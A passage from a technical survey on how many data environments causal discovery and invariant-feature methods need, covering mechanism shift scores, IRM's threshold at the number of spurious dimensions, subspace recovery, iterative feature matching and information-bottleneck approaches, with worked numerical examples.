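With a = 1 and both variances equal to 10, the reverse coefficient is 0.5. It rises to 0.667 if v1 becomes 20, and falls to 0.333 if v1 becomes 20 and v2 becomes 40. Two environments therefore reveal the direction even if both variables are disturbed, unless both variances change by the same factor, which leaves the reverse coefficient at 0.5. ICP cannot handle the case where both variables are disturbed.

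Two environments can also orient a longer chain. If X1 causes X2 and X2 causes X3, a change in the noise of X1 alone reveals both arrows, because each regression of a cause on its effect changes. If X1 also causes X3 directly, a change in the noise of X2 still identifies the whole graph, but a change in the noise of X1 leaves the direction between X2 and X3 open. More environments that change only X1 would not help. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes more generally that repeating an uninformative intervention may resolve nothing. In Ghassami and colleagues' simulations with ten variables and two environments, changing the noise of one variable reduced the share of arrows without a direction by only 8 percent, compared with a method based on conditional independence alone.

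Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*, drop the linear model and let the mechanisms change. They add the environment label, C, to the data as an extra variable. If a variable V depends on C whatever other variables they condition on, they conclude that its mechanism changes. Suppose V has a neighbour W whose mechanism does not change. W causes V if W is independent of C without conditioning on V, and V causes W if the independence appears only after conditioning on V.

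When both mechanisms change, this test cannot give the direction. Huang and colleagues then assume that the distribution of a cause and the mechanism that produces its effect change independently. If we reverse the arrow, the distribution of the effect and the distribution of the cause given the effect usually change together, since each depends on both of the true mechanisms. Two environments give only one change in each distribution, so measuring whether the changes are related takes many environments or a long time series.

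Their theorem identifies the whole graph if, for every pair of adjacent variables, at least one of the two mechanisms changes, and the changes are independent if both do. It allows hidden common causes only if their values are constant within each environment. The theorem specifies which changes must occur, but not how many environments would be enough to produce them.

### Counting environments when few mechanisms change

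Perry and colleagues do derive such a number. They assume the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which says that only some of a system's mechanisms differ between environments. With two variables, this is enough to find the causal direction. If X1 causes X2 and only the distribution of X1 changes, the true graph has one changed mechanism. The reversed graph needs two changes, in the distribution of X2 and in the distribution of X1 given X2. The counts are the same if only the mechanism of X2 changes.

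For larger graphs, the Mechanism Shift Score compares every pair of environments. It counts the variables whose distribution given their supposed parents differs between the two, and adds up these counts over all pairs. Under faithfulness, every change in a true mechanism also appears in any other graph, so no graph can score lower than the true one. Other graphs may tie with it, and additional environments break the ties.

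Let M be the number of graphs in the Markov equivalence class and ρ the probability that a given mechanism differs between two environments. If ρ is the same for all variables, Perry and colleagues' bound becomes

P(only the true graph has the lowest score) ≥ 1 − M · (1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^⌊E/2⌋

The product ρ(1 − ρ) is the probability that one given mechanism changes while another does not, and it is largest when ρ is one half. For three variables that are all adjacent, M is 6, and the bound guarantees 95 percent success with 34 environments at ρ = 0.5, or with 102 at ρ = 0.1 or ρ = 0.9. For ten variables that are all adjacent, M is about 3.6 million, but 126 environments are enough at ρ = 0.5. Far fewer environments would probably be enough in practice, because the proof adds up the chances of failure over all graphs in the class and uses only separate pairs of environments.

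The method depends on comparing environments in pairs. In a pooled analysis with a single environment label, a mechanism counts as changing if it differs in any environment. With enough environments, every mechanism counts as changing, and the label no longer helps determine causal direction. In simulations with six variables and perfect tests, the pairwise score recovered the whole graph as the number of environments grew, while a pooled method eventually identified only the equivalence class.

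Perry and colleagues also applied the score to measurements of 11 proteins in nine experimental environments. A single graph had the lowest score, and most of its arrows matched the accepted network. Published results conflict on the direction of the rest. The match is encouraging, but the accepted network is an imperfect standard, and Perry and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity is hard to verify.

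### Three environments for a graph of any size

The lowest count for nonlinear models comes from nearly the opposite assumption, that the noise of every variable changes while every function stays the same. Montagna (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, proves that three environments, one base and two auxiliary, then identify the graph for any number of variables. He assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that its variance changes for every variable in both auxiliary environments, and that the functions are invertible, so the observed values determine the noise.

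Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the noise terms with respect to the observed variables. Apart from its diagonal, J has a zero wherever one variable is not a parent of another, so its pattern of zeros gives the graph. The learner computes the second derivatives of the log density in each environment, at the point where all noise terms equal their means, and subtracts those of each auxiliary environment from those of the base. A term that depends only on the unknown functions cancels, which leaves

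H₁ = JᵀΩ₁J and H₂ = JᵀΩ₂J

The matrices Ω₁ and Ω₂ are diagonal because the noise terms are independent. It follows that

H₁⁻¹H₂ = J⁻¹(Ω₁⁻¹Ω₂)J

The left side is known from the data. If the diagonal entries of Ω₁⁻¹Ω₂ all differ, its eigenvectors determine J up to the scale and order of its rows. Scale does not affect the zeros, and the absence of cycles fixes the order. A single auxiliary environment would give only H₁, which many matrices J can produce. In a linear model, the term that has to cancel is already zero, so the base and one auxiliary environment give both equations. Ghassami and colleagues' example also uses two environments and has the same exception, when both variances change by the same factor.

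Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle*, remove the restriction to Gaussian noise and still need only three environments. They use first derivatives of the log density, again subtracting each auxiliary environment's from the base environment's. For a variable with no effects, the ratio of the two differences depends only on that variable's own noise and so is independent of all the other variables, which is generally not true for a variable with effects. The learner can therefore find a variable at the end of the causal order, remove it, and repeat. Montagna and Locatello also prove that the functions can be recovered, up to a relabelling of the noise values.

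The lower bound of about log₂ N applies to hard interventions and to a learner who uses only conditional independences, so it doesn't conflict with the three-environment result. A hard intervention removes the arrows into its targets, so an experiment that randomized every variable would reveal nothing about the graph. A change in noise leaves all arrows in place, so one environment can disturb every variable and still carry information about each of them. The three-environment result also uses the exact shape of the distributions and the assumption that no function changes. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves that on the order of log d environments suffice even with unknown targets, in a model whose d causal variables are themselves hidden.

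If some noise terms do not change, the three-environment theorem no longer applies. Montagna and Locatello show that this failure can be detected from the data, but they leave open which parts of the graph remain identifiable. Estimation is also difficult, even with three environments. With 3,000 simulated observations from each of three environments, their method's error in the causal order, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.1 for three variables and 0.3 for 20. Methods designed for a single environment did no better than a random order on the same problems.

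## How many environments are needed when the causes are linearly mixed into the data?

Most environment counts for direct causes and causal graphs assume that the learner measures the causal variables themselves. If it receives only linear mixtures of them, it first has to construct the stable features from those mixtures. The best-known objective for this task, invariant risk minimization (IRM), needs more than d_s environments, where d_s is the number of spurious dimensions. With d_s or fewer, a rule that uses spurious features can satisfy IRM's invariance condition and have a lower training error than the rule that ignores them.

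### Why subset search fails on raw inputs

For a small image of 28 by 28 pixels, ICP would have to test about 10^236 subsets of the 784 pixels. No subset of pixels is the right answer, so a faster search would not help. The same pixel may show part of a cow in one photograph and grass in the next, and any set of pixels large enough to show the cow's shape also shows some of the background. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation takes place between the objects in front of the camera, not between pixels.

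In the simplest version of the problem, each input is a weighted sum of stable and spurious features, and the learner has to find the weights that undo the mixing.

### The IRM objective

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. (Arjovsky and colleagues use the word "classifier" even when the target is a number.) Let R^e(w∘Φ) be the average error of the combined predictor in environment e. The objective is

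minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ)

subject to: w has the lowest error of all classifiers on top of Φ, in every training environment e

The sum is the ordinary training error, so minimizing it without the constraint would be empirical risk minimization (ERM). The constraint rules out representations whose best classifier differs between environments. In the cow pictures, the best weight on "green" differs between environments, so a representation that outputs greenness should violate the constraint.

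This problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains an optimization problem of its own. In the practical version, IRMv1, Φ outputs the prediction itself, the classifier is fixed at the number 1, and a penalty replaces the constraint:

minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (derivative of R^e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero if scaling all predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in environment e. The number λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

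Arjovsky and colleagues rejected a more obvious penalty, the distance between w and the best classifier for each environment, because it is discontinuous at the solution, whereas the derivative is continuous there. As Φ shrinks a spurious feature towards zero, the best classifier's weight on that feature grows to compensate, so the distance grows without limit and then drops to zero when the feature disappears.

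Fixing the classifier at 1 loses no generality when everything is linear. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a linear rule is an invariant predictor for some representation exactly when the derivative is zero in every environment. For squared error and variables with mean zero, this means the prediction is uncorrelated with its residual in every environment.

The earlier example, in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, shows what this condition can do. The noise in X1 and in Y has variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. For the rule aX1 + bX2, the condition is

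σ² · [(a + b)² + b² − a − 2b] + b² = 0

With one environment, the solutions form an ellipse in the plane of a and b. The most accurate rule on the ellipse is the ordinary regression, with a = 0.091 and b = 0.909 at σ² = 10, so IRM and ERM give the same result. With both environments, the equation has to hold for two values of σ², which is possible only if b² and the bracket are both zero, so b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. The total error is 60 for a = 0 and 30 for a = 1, so the IRM solution uses X1 alone. IRM would find the same rule if the inputs were X1 + X2 and X1 − X2 instead, because any linear rule for X1 and X2 is also a linear rule for these mixtures.

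Two environments are enough here, with one spurious dimension. The question is how this number grows with the size of the problem.

### One degree of freedom per environment

Arjovsky and colleagues give the first general count in their Theorem 9. It applies to the linear problem introduced earlier, in which the learner sees d inputs X that mix stable hidden features Z1 with other features Z2. The theorem assumes that some linear map recovers Z1 from X, and that Y is a linear function of Z1 plus mean-zero noise ε that is independent of Z1. Unlike the corresponding theorem for ICP, it does not require Gaussian data, a causal graph or particular types of intervention.

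Let Φ be a linear representation of rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent combinations of the inputs. Suppose that one classifier on top of Φ is optimal in every training environment. By Theorem 9, the resulting predictor is then invariant in all environments that leave the relation between Z1 and Y intact, provided that the training environments lie in "linear general position". This assumption has two parts. The number of environments must satisfy

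E > d − r + d/r

and the environments must differ enough that a certain set of vectors, one per environment, spans more than d − r dimensions.

The proof shows what these vectors are. Let x be the difference between the coefficients of the candidate rule and those of the true invariant rule, both written as weights on the raw inputs. In environment e, the covariance between the inputs and the candidate's error is

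q_e = E[XXᵀ] x − E[Xε]

If the classifier is optimal in environment e, the error must be uncorrelated with every feature that Φ keeps, so q_e must lie in the space of directions that Φ discards. This space has only d − r dimensions. If x is not zero, linear general position means that the vectors q_e span more than d − r dimensions, so they cannot all lie in that space. Therefore x is zero, and the candidate is the true invariant rule.

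Arjovsky and colleagues describe each new environment as removing one degree of freedom from the space of invariant solutions. An environment that contributes a new direction q_e removes one of the d − r dimensions in which a wrong rule's errors can go undetected. By this reasoning, d − r + 1 environments would be enough to rule out any one wrong rule.

The term d/r arises because the environments have to rule out all wrong rules at once. A wrong rule has d coefficients, and some choice of them might make the vectors q_e all fit into a space of d − r dimensions. Any d − r vectors fit into such a space, but each further vector has to meet r conditions to fit into the same one. E environments therefore impose r(E − d + r) conditions on d free coefficients. When E exceeds d − r + d/r, there are more conditions than coefficients, and a solution exists only by coincidence. Arjovsky and colleagues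 make this precise by proving that the covariance matrices for which general position fails have measure zero, so a random choice from a continuous distribution would almost never produce them.

For d = 10 inputs and a representation of rank 5, the bound is 10 − 5 + 2 = 7, so the theorem requires at least 8 environments. For rank 1, the bound is 10 − 1 + 10 = 19, so the theorem requires at least 20. Representations that keep more of the input need fewer environments because they leave fewer dimensions in which errors can go undetected.

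Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and expect two environments to be enough in many problems. In the example above, d = 2 and r = 1, so the theorem requires at least four environments, but two were enough. The theorem requires more partly because it uses invariance alone to rule out every wrong rule, including the rule that always predicts zero. IRM can discard that rule because it is inaccurate.

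### A threshold at the number of spurious dimensions

Theorem 9 gives a number of environments that is enough, but not what happens with fewer. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, settle this for a simple classification model. The label y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. Given the label, the hidden features are Gaussian:

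- The invariant features z_c have mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c², the same in every environment.
- The d_s spurious features z_s have mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², both of which depend on the environment e.

All features are independent of one another given the label. The learner observes x, a linear mixture of z_c and z_s from which both can in principle be recovered, and has unlimited data from each environment. In the cow example, z_c would describe the animal's shape, z_s the background, and μ_e how backgrounds correlate with animals in country e.

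The model is written as if the label y caused the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that the same distribution arises if the invariant features determine the probability of y through a logistic regression with coefficients 2μ_c/σ_c². The target is therefore the stable predictor of y, and it remains open whether its features cause y or are caused by it.

The optimal invariant predictor is the most accurate classifier that uses only z_c. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, under conditions they describe as mild, it is the global optimum of the IRM objective if and only if E > d_s. If E ≤ d_s and the spurious means are linearly independent, some linear representation that includes spurious features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training error than the optimal invariant predictor. In *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) use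 "environment complexity" for the number of environments a method needs to learn the optimal invariant predictor, given unlimited data from each. IRM's environment complexity in this model grows linearly with d_s.

The reason for the threshold is visible in the formula for the best classifier. Take a direction p of length 1 in the space of spurious features, and let the representation output the single number p·z_s. Given the label, this number has mean y·(p·μ_e) and variance σ_e², so its optimal coefficient in environment e is

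2(p·μ_e)/σ_e²

The coefficient is the same in all environments if p·μ_e equals σ_e² times a constant m in each one. This gives one linear equation per environment in the d_s entries of p, so a solution always exists when there are at most d_s environments and their means are linearly independent.

A representation that outputs z_c together with p·z_s then satisfies the constraint. It is also more accurate in training than the optimal invariant predictor, because its classifier is optimal and uses strictly more information. IRM selects the most accurate rule that meets the constraint, so it will select this one. The accuracy term, which earlier ruled out always predicting zero, here rules out the invariant predictor.

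### A spurious rule that two environments cannot expose

The smallest interesting case has two spurious features. Suppose their means are (1, 0) in the first environment and (0, 1) in the second, and there is also one invariant feature with mean 0.5. All variances are 1, and both labels are equally likely. A different spurious feature is informative in each environment, so neither is stable, but their rescaled sum, given by the direction p = (1, 1)/√2, has mean 0.707 in both. The table gives the optimal coefficient of each feature, including in a possible third environment with spurious mean (−1, 0.5).

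| Feature | Mean (1, 0) | Mean (0, 1) | Mean (−1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| invariant feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| first spurious feature | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| second spurious feature | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| sum of both, divided by √2 | 1.414 | 1.414 | −0.707 |

With the first two environments, the rescaled sum looks as stable as the invariant feature and predicts the label better. Suppose a test environment reverses the correlations, with spurious mean (−1, −1). The accuracies can be calculated from the Gaussian distribution.

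| Rule | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| invariant feature only | 69% | 69% |
| sum of spurious features only | 76% | 8% |
| both | 81% | 19% |

IRM chooses the rule in the last row. If the two environments supply equal amounts of data, ERM with logistic loss chooses the same rule, because the two spurious features play symmetric roles in the pooled data and ERM gives them equal weights. That rule already satisfies IRM's constraint, so adding the constraint changes nothing, and IRM is as vulnerable to the reversal as ERM.

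A stricter definition of invariance would not help either. The label and the rescaled sum have the same joint distribution in both environments, so the sum would satisfy even ICP's requirement that the whole distribution stay fixed. No method could reject the sum from these data alone, because the same two distributions also arise from a model in which the sum is a truly invariant feature and only the difference between the two spurious features varies.

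The third environment in the table rules out the sum, because the sum's optimal coefficient there is −0.707 instead of 1.414. No other spurious direction is invariant across all three environments either. With equal variances, an invariant direction must have the same inner product with all three means, and only the zero vector does.

Any two points in a plane lie on a line, and the direction perpendicular to that line gives both the same value. If a third point is off the line, no direction gives all three the same value. In d_s dimensions, d_s points always lie on a common hyperplane, but one more point can lie outside it. An extra environment helps only if its mean lies outside that hyperplane. For example, a third environment with mean (3, −2) is very different from the first two but lies on the same line, so the sum keeps its coefficient of 1.414.

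### Rules that use only spurious features

We cannot tell from the threshold alone how much harm IRM's solution would do below it. A rule could achieve lower training error than the invariant rule by using a tiny amount of information from a spurious feature, and still be close to the invariant rule. So Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove Theorem 5.3, which is about rules that use no invariant features at all.

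With E ≤ d_s and linearly independent means, a rule that uses only spurious features satisfies IRM's constraint. It makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

σ_e · m > ‖μ_c‖/σ_c

and where the labels are not too unbalanced. Here, m is the largest constant for which some direction of length 1 solves the equations above. The left side measures how well the spurious direction separates the two labels, and the right side does the same for the invariant features. In the worked example, the values are 0.707 and 0.5, which is why the spurious sum alone reaches 76 percent and the invariant feature only 69. If the invariant feature had mean 1, it would reach 84 percent, and the condition would fail.

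How often the condition holds depends on the geometry of the means, which Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated. They drew each environment's spurious mean around a common random centre, with more variation between environments than in the centre itself. With spurious variance 1, the left side was close to √(d_s − E). The right side is about √d_c for invariant means drawn from a standard Gaussian, where d_c is the number of invariant dimensions. The spurious rule therefore remains more accurate until E reaches about d_s − d_c, which would be about 90 environments with 100 spurious and 10 invariant dimensions.

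IRM would not normally choose the purely spurious rule, because a rule that also uses the invariant features does even better. But the theorem shows that the spurious part of the solution can carry more weight than the invariant part, and that a rule can be stable and highly accurate without containing any invariant information.

Rosenfeld and colleagues extend these results to several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalizes differences in error between environments. In the worked example, each rule in the accuracy table has the same error in both training environments, so this penalty is always zero and the objective again favours the rule that uses everything.

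### How the two bounds compare

Theorem 9 and the d_s threshold are both based on the idea that each environment removes one degree of freedom, but the threshold improves on the theorem in three ways.

The threshold is lower than the number of environments Theorem 9 requires. If the 10 inputs are a mixture of 5 invariant and 5 spurious features, the ideal representation has rank 5, so Theorem 9 requires 8 environments, while the threshold is 6. With 1 invariant and 9 spurious features, Theorem 9 requires 20 environments, while the threshold is 10.

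The threshold also depends on the number of spurious features, not the number of inputs. Rosenfeld and colleagues give the example of images that have many pixels but vary in only a few underlying ways. For 784 pixels and a representation of rank 5, the formula in Theorem 9 gives 936 environments, whereas the threshold is 6 if only 5 of the underlying dimensions are spurious. This somewhat overstates the gap for purely linear mixtures, because a learner could first compress the images to the few dimensions in which they vary.

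The third improvement is that the threshold comes with a lower bound, so it describes when IRM fails as well as when it works. The threshold also applies to the solution of the IRM objective. Theorem 9 applies to representations of a given rank, but the objective does not reward a high rank, so the theorem does not determine how many environments IRM's solution needs.

Theorem 9 allows non-Gaussian data and arbitrary correlations between the spurious features, the invariant features and the noise, whereas the threshold result assumes independent Gaussian features with a common variance. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, obtain a similar count for a regression problem in which each spurious feature is a multiple of Y plus noise, and the multiples change between environments. Apart from exceptional cases, exact invariance identifies the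 invariant features if the differences between the environments' vectors of multiples span all d_s spurious dimensions, which takes at least d_s + 1 environments. Zhou and colleagues present this condition as sufficient but not necessary, and note that fewer environments may be enough when the spurious variation has a simpler structure. If the multiples are the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the invariant features.

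### When d_s + 1 environments are not enough

Rosenfeld and colleagues' proof that IRM succeeds when E > d_s does not cover the case of exactly d_s + 1 environments. The proof assumes that no spurious mean is a weighted sum of the others with weights adding up to 1. It also assumes that a certain ratio, computed from the variances and from the weights that express one mean in terms of the others, differs between at least two environments. With d_s + 1 environments, the means satisfy only one linear relation, so every environment has the same ratio and the second assumption cannot hold.

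If the variances are equal, this does no harm, because the geometric argument above covers that case. If they differ, IRM can fail. Take one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and one spurious feature with mean 1 and variance 1 in the first environment and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second. Here, d_s is 1 and E is 2. The spurious feature alone has optimal coefficients 2 and 1.333, so it is not stable. But consider the combination

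2.414 · z_c + z_s

The combination has a mean of 3.414 in the first environment and 4.414 in the second, with variances of 6.828 and 8.828. Twice the mean divided by the variance is 1 in both environments, so the combination satisfies IRM's constraint. With equally likely labels, its accuracy is 90 percent in the first environment and 93 percent in the second, compared with 84 percent for the invariant feature. IRM therefore selects it over the invariant feature, although its accuracy falls to 16 percent in a test environment where the spurious feature has mean −5 and variance 1.

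A third environment removes the problem for almost all values of its mean and variance. In general, d_s + 2 environments can satisfy both assumptions, and the proof works when they do. So the threshold is d_s + 1 when the spurious variances are equal and may be d_s + 2 when they differ.

### How demanding the threshold is

An extra environment makes little difference if d_s, the number of spurious dimensions, is large. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect this for complex data, where they anticipate fewer environments than invariant dimensions and far fewer invariant dimensions than spurious ones. In a talk on the paper, they said that having more than d_s environments seems unachievable in practice. A photograph's background, for example, can vary in hundreds of ways, while a typical dataset comes from a few sources. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that the argument from degrees of freedom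 does not hold for nonlinear mixtures.

Lopez-Paz (2026), who helped develop IRM, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* that the evidence for its advantage over ERM was limited. He also calls learning invariant mechanisms from single labels severely underspecified.

But this threshold applies to IRM and similar objectives, and fewer environments sometimes contain enough information to identify the invariant features. IRM uses only the best classifier in each environment and ignores other differences between the distributions. In the same Gaussian model, Wang and colleagues can recover the invariant features from two environments when the variance of the spurious features changes as well as their mean. Rosenfeld and colleagues thought that the number of environments probably has to grow linearly with d_s without stronger assumptions, but that the right assumptions might reduce it to the order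 of √d_s or even log d_s.

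## Can stronger assumptions reduce the number of environments?

Two environments can be enough to find the invariant features, however many spurious dimensions there are, if the learner can assume more about how the environments differ. Methods that reduce the number of environments needed compare the distribution of the features given the label, not just the best classifier in each environment. They assume that the invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, as they do in Rosenfeld and colleagues' Gaussian model. If the distribution of the causes changes between environments, this assumption can fail, and the methods may keep the spurious features and discard the causes.

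### Subspace recovery from means and covariances

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) proposes two methods for the Gaussian model. Both find the directions in which spurious features affect the inputs, remove those directions, and train an ordinary classifier on what remains.

The first method, ISR-Mean, uses the average input among examples with label +1. In environment e, this average is Aμ_c + Bμ_e, where the matrices A and B describe how the invariant and spurious features are mixed into the inputs. Aμ_c is the same in every environment, so subtracting the averages of two environments leaves only a spurious direction, B(μ_1 − μ_2). ISR-Mean needs d_s linearly independent differences to span all the spurious directions, and E environments give at most E − 1. It therefore needs d_s + 1 environments, and their spurious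 means must not all lie in one hyperplane.

That is no fewer environments than IRM needs, but ISR-Mean places no condition on the variances. It solves the earlier problem where IRM failed because one spurious feature had a different mean and variance in each of two environments. The average inputs in those environments are (1, 1) and (1, 2). Their difference points along the spurious feature, so removing that direction leaves the invariant feature.

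The second method, ISR-Cov, compares the covariance matrices of the inputs among examples with label +1. In environment e, this matrix is σ_c²AAᵀ + σ_e²BBᵀ, so the difference between two environments is

(σ_1² − σ_2²) · BBᵀ

This matrix maps a direction to zero exactly when that direction has no spurious component. A single subtraction identifies all d_s spurious dimensions because they share one variance in the model, so a change in that variance affects them all. Two environments are therefore enough if their spurious variances differ.

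In the earlier example, the two environments had spurious means (1, 0) and (0, 1) and equal variances. If the variance of both spurious features instead rises from 1 to 2 in the second environment, IRM still accepts the spurious feature p·z_s with p = (1, 2)/√5, because its optimal coefficient is 0.894 in both environments. But the variance of every spurious combination doubles, so ISR-Cov rejects them all. With equal variances, the two covariance matrices are identical, so ISR-Cov cannot tell spurious features from invariant ones.

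Wang and colleagues tested both methods on simulated data with five invariant and five spurious features. When all variances were equal, ISR-Mean matched the optimal invariant predictor with more than five environments. When the spurious variances differed, ISR-Cov matched it with two environments. Both methods must determine how many directions to keep. With unlimited data, they can count the directions in which nothing changes, but with limited data and similar variances, estimation error can make a small change look like no change. If one spurious feature's variance stayed fixed while the others changed, ISR-Cov would treat that feature as invariant.

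In a later, extended paper, Wang and colleagues use every class to reduce the number of environments that the method based on means needs. With k classes, E environments give up to k(E − 1) differences in class means, so d_s/k + 1 environments are enough, with the fraction rounded up. For 100 spurious dimensions and ten classes, that is 11 environments instead of 101. The original model has two classes but still needs d_s + 1 environments, because the two class means are negatives of each other and the second adds no information. The reduction also disappears if each environment shifts all classes in the same way, as a change in lighting might.

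### Iterative feature matching

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, allow the spurious features to have any covariance matrix, as long as each environment adds its own random component to it. They prove that ERM and IRM can still fail with d_s or fewer environments. For IRM, the spurious directions whose best coefficient is 1 in a given environment form an ellipsoid through the origin. If the spurious means are linearly independent, up to d_s of these ellipsoids always share a point other than the origin, which gives a spurious feature that satisfies IRM's constraint.

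Their own method, iterative feature matching (IFM), divides the environments into separate groups and uses one group per round:

1. Find the largest set of perpendicular directions for which the covariance of the projected data, given the label, is the same in every environment of the group.
2. Discard the other directions, and repeat with a new group until only r directions remain, where r is the number of invariant features.
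3. Train an ordinary classifier on the remaining directions.

Invariant features match in every group, so choosing the largest set ensures that IFM never discards them. Some spurious directions also match by chance, but with high probability each round removes at least half of the spurious dimensions. Going from 32 spurious dimensions to 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 0 takes five rounds, and starting from 1,024 takes ten.

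The new groups matter because a learner can fit a false solution to environments it has already seen. A direction in 32 spurious dimensions has 31 free parameters, while equal variance across ten environments imposes only nine conditions, so a learner that uses all ten together may find a spurious direction that satisfies every condition. IFM has to choose a set of directions using only the first group. The spurious directions it keeps have matching variances in that group, but the random covariances in the second group are independent of that choice, so most of those directions fail the test there.

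Chen and colleagues describe the total as O(log d_s) environments. This ignores some logarithmic factors, because the size of each group in their proof can grow with log d_s, in which case the total is closer to (log d_s)², with unspecified constants. That is still far below d_s when d_s is large. The learner also needs to know r. If r is set too high, IFM may stop while spurious directions remain, and if it is set too low, IFM never reaches its stopping point.

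In simulations with 32 spurious dimensions and between 3 and 15 environments, IFM had the highest test accuracy of the methods compared. Chen and colleagues also trained neural networks to recognize handwritten digits with added noise correlated with the digit. With a three-layer network, accuracy was 56 percent for both ERM and IRM, 75.5 percent when each layer matched features across a separate group of environments, and 77.9 percent when every layer matched features across all the environments. The proof requires separate groups, but they gave no advantage in this experiment.

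### Why a two-environment method can be brittle

Chen and colleagues show in an appendix that two environments are enough even in their own model. Their algorithm subtracts one environment's covariance matrix from the other's, as ISR-Cov does, and removes every direction that contributes to the difference.

The two-environment algorithm needs fewer environments than IFM because its test is stricter. It keeps a direction only if the direction's covariance with every input is the same in both environments. Suppose two independent spurious features have variances 1 and 2 in the first environment, and 2 and 1 in the second. Their sum has variance 3 in both, so it passes IFM's test. But the sum's covariance with the first feature rises from 1 to 2, so the two-environment algorithm rejects it.

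Chen and colleagues nevertheless call this algorithm "extremely brittle" and too dependent on the data model to extend to other settings. It works only if the covariance of the invariant features cancels exactly. If that covariance changes even slightly, the invariant directions contribute to the difference, and the algorithm may remove them too.

Wang and colleagues, who developed ISR-Cov at about the same time, reduce the effect of estimation error by combining many pairs of environments. They also tested ISR-Cov outside the Gaussian model, using it to replace the last layer of a neural network trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Accuracy on the worst-performing of the four combinations of bird and background rose from 63 to 82 percent. This suggests that the approach is less fragile than Chen and colleagues feared. However, the test was favourable because the two environments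 were images with water backgrounds and images with land backgrounds, so the environment label directly identified the spurious feature.

### When the distribution of the cause changes

In the example where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, the invariant feature's distribution given the target differs between environments. The noise variance in both X1 and Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The table shows each feature's distribution given Y = y.

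| Feature | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | mean 0.5y, variance 5 | mean 0.5y, variance 10 |
| X2 | mean y, variance 1 | mean y, variance 1 |

The distribution of X2 given Y is the same in both environments because the equation for X2 does not change, while the distribution of X1 given Y differs. A method that matches distributions given the target would therefore keep X2, the spurious feature, and discard X1, the cause. Subtracting the covariance matrices gives the same wrong answer, and comparing the means does not help because they are equal. IRM does find X1 from these two environments.

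Wang and colleagues also have a version for regression, in which the invariant features determine the target. It needs d_s + 1 environments and still assumes that the invariant features have the same distribution in all of them, so it does not cover this example either.

*Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) studies environments in which this distribution does change, such as hospitals with different proportions of smokers but the same relation between smoking and lung cancer. If some cases are harder to predict than others, even the correct rule makes more errors where hard cases are more common. A method that requires equal error in every environment can therefore reject that rule, even with unlimited data. IRM does not have this problem in principle, but it can need much more data from each environment.

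Wong and colleagues weight the examples so that the invariant features have the same distribution in each pair of environments, and then require equal weighted error. For a linear regression problem in which the spurious features are multiples of Y plus noise, they prove that this removes the spurious features if there are more than d_s sufficiently varied environments. So when the distribution of the causes can change, the guarantee again needs a number of environments linear in d_s, although the theorem does not show that fewer would fail. The theorem also assumes that the correct weights are known. These depend on the invariant features the learner is trying to find, so the practical algorithm has to estimate both together.

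### When more environments do not help

All these counts assume that differences between environments can reveal which features are spurious. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that this assumption can fail in classification when the invariant features are fully informative, meaning that the rest of the input adds no information about the label. They argue that most datasets labelled by people meet this condition, since someone who labels a picture "cow" usually relies on the animal and not the pasture.

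In their simplest example, the invariant feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is equal to it. The spurious feature is also 0 or 1, and agrees with the invariant one more than half the time, with a rate that depends on the environment. Consider a classifier that predicts 1 when

invariant feature + 0.5 · spurious feature ≥ 0.75

The classifier labels all four combinations correctly, so it has zero error in every environment of this kind, and even infinitely many such environments could not rule it out. But if the spurious feature takes the value 3 in a test environment, the classifier always predicts 1.

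Ahuja and colleagues also prove that sometimes no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success. In the case they consider, a linear boundary in the space of invariant features determines the label, apart from random labelling errors. If the invariant features in training stay within a bounded region and leave a gap on both sides of the boundary, a slightly tilted boundary gives the same labels for all the training data. A test environment can then contain points that the two boundaries label differently. More training environments with the same gap would not help. Linear regression avoids this problem because the values of a linear function within a small region determine it everywhere.

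The problem becomes solvable if the invariant features in the test environments stay within the range seen in training. ERM and IRM can still fail when the spurious features move outside their range, so Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which favours representations that keep little information about the input. Among the rules with equally low error, their method chooses the one whose output has the lowest entropy, or in practice the lowest variance. A rule that also uses the spurious features has a more variable output, so the method discards it. Their proof assumes that the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded noise. The proof requires no minimum number of environments, so one is enough if it covers the full range of the invariant features.

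This does not extend to partially informative invariant features, as in the Gaussian model or the example with X1 and X2. In those cases the spurious features improve accuracy, so the bottleneck alone does not remove them. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the bottleneck with IRM's constraint, and their guarantee for regression requires more than 2d environments for d inputs.

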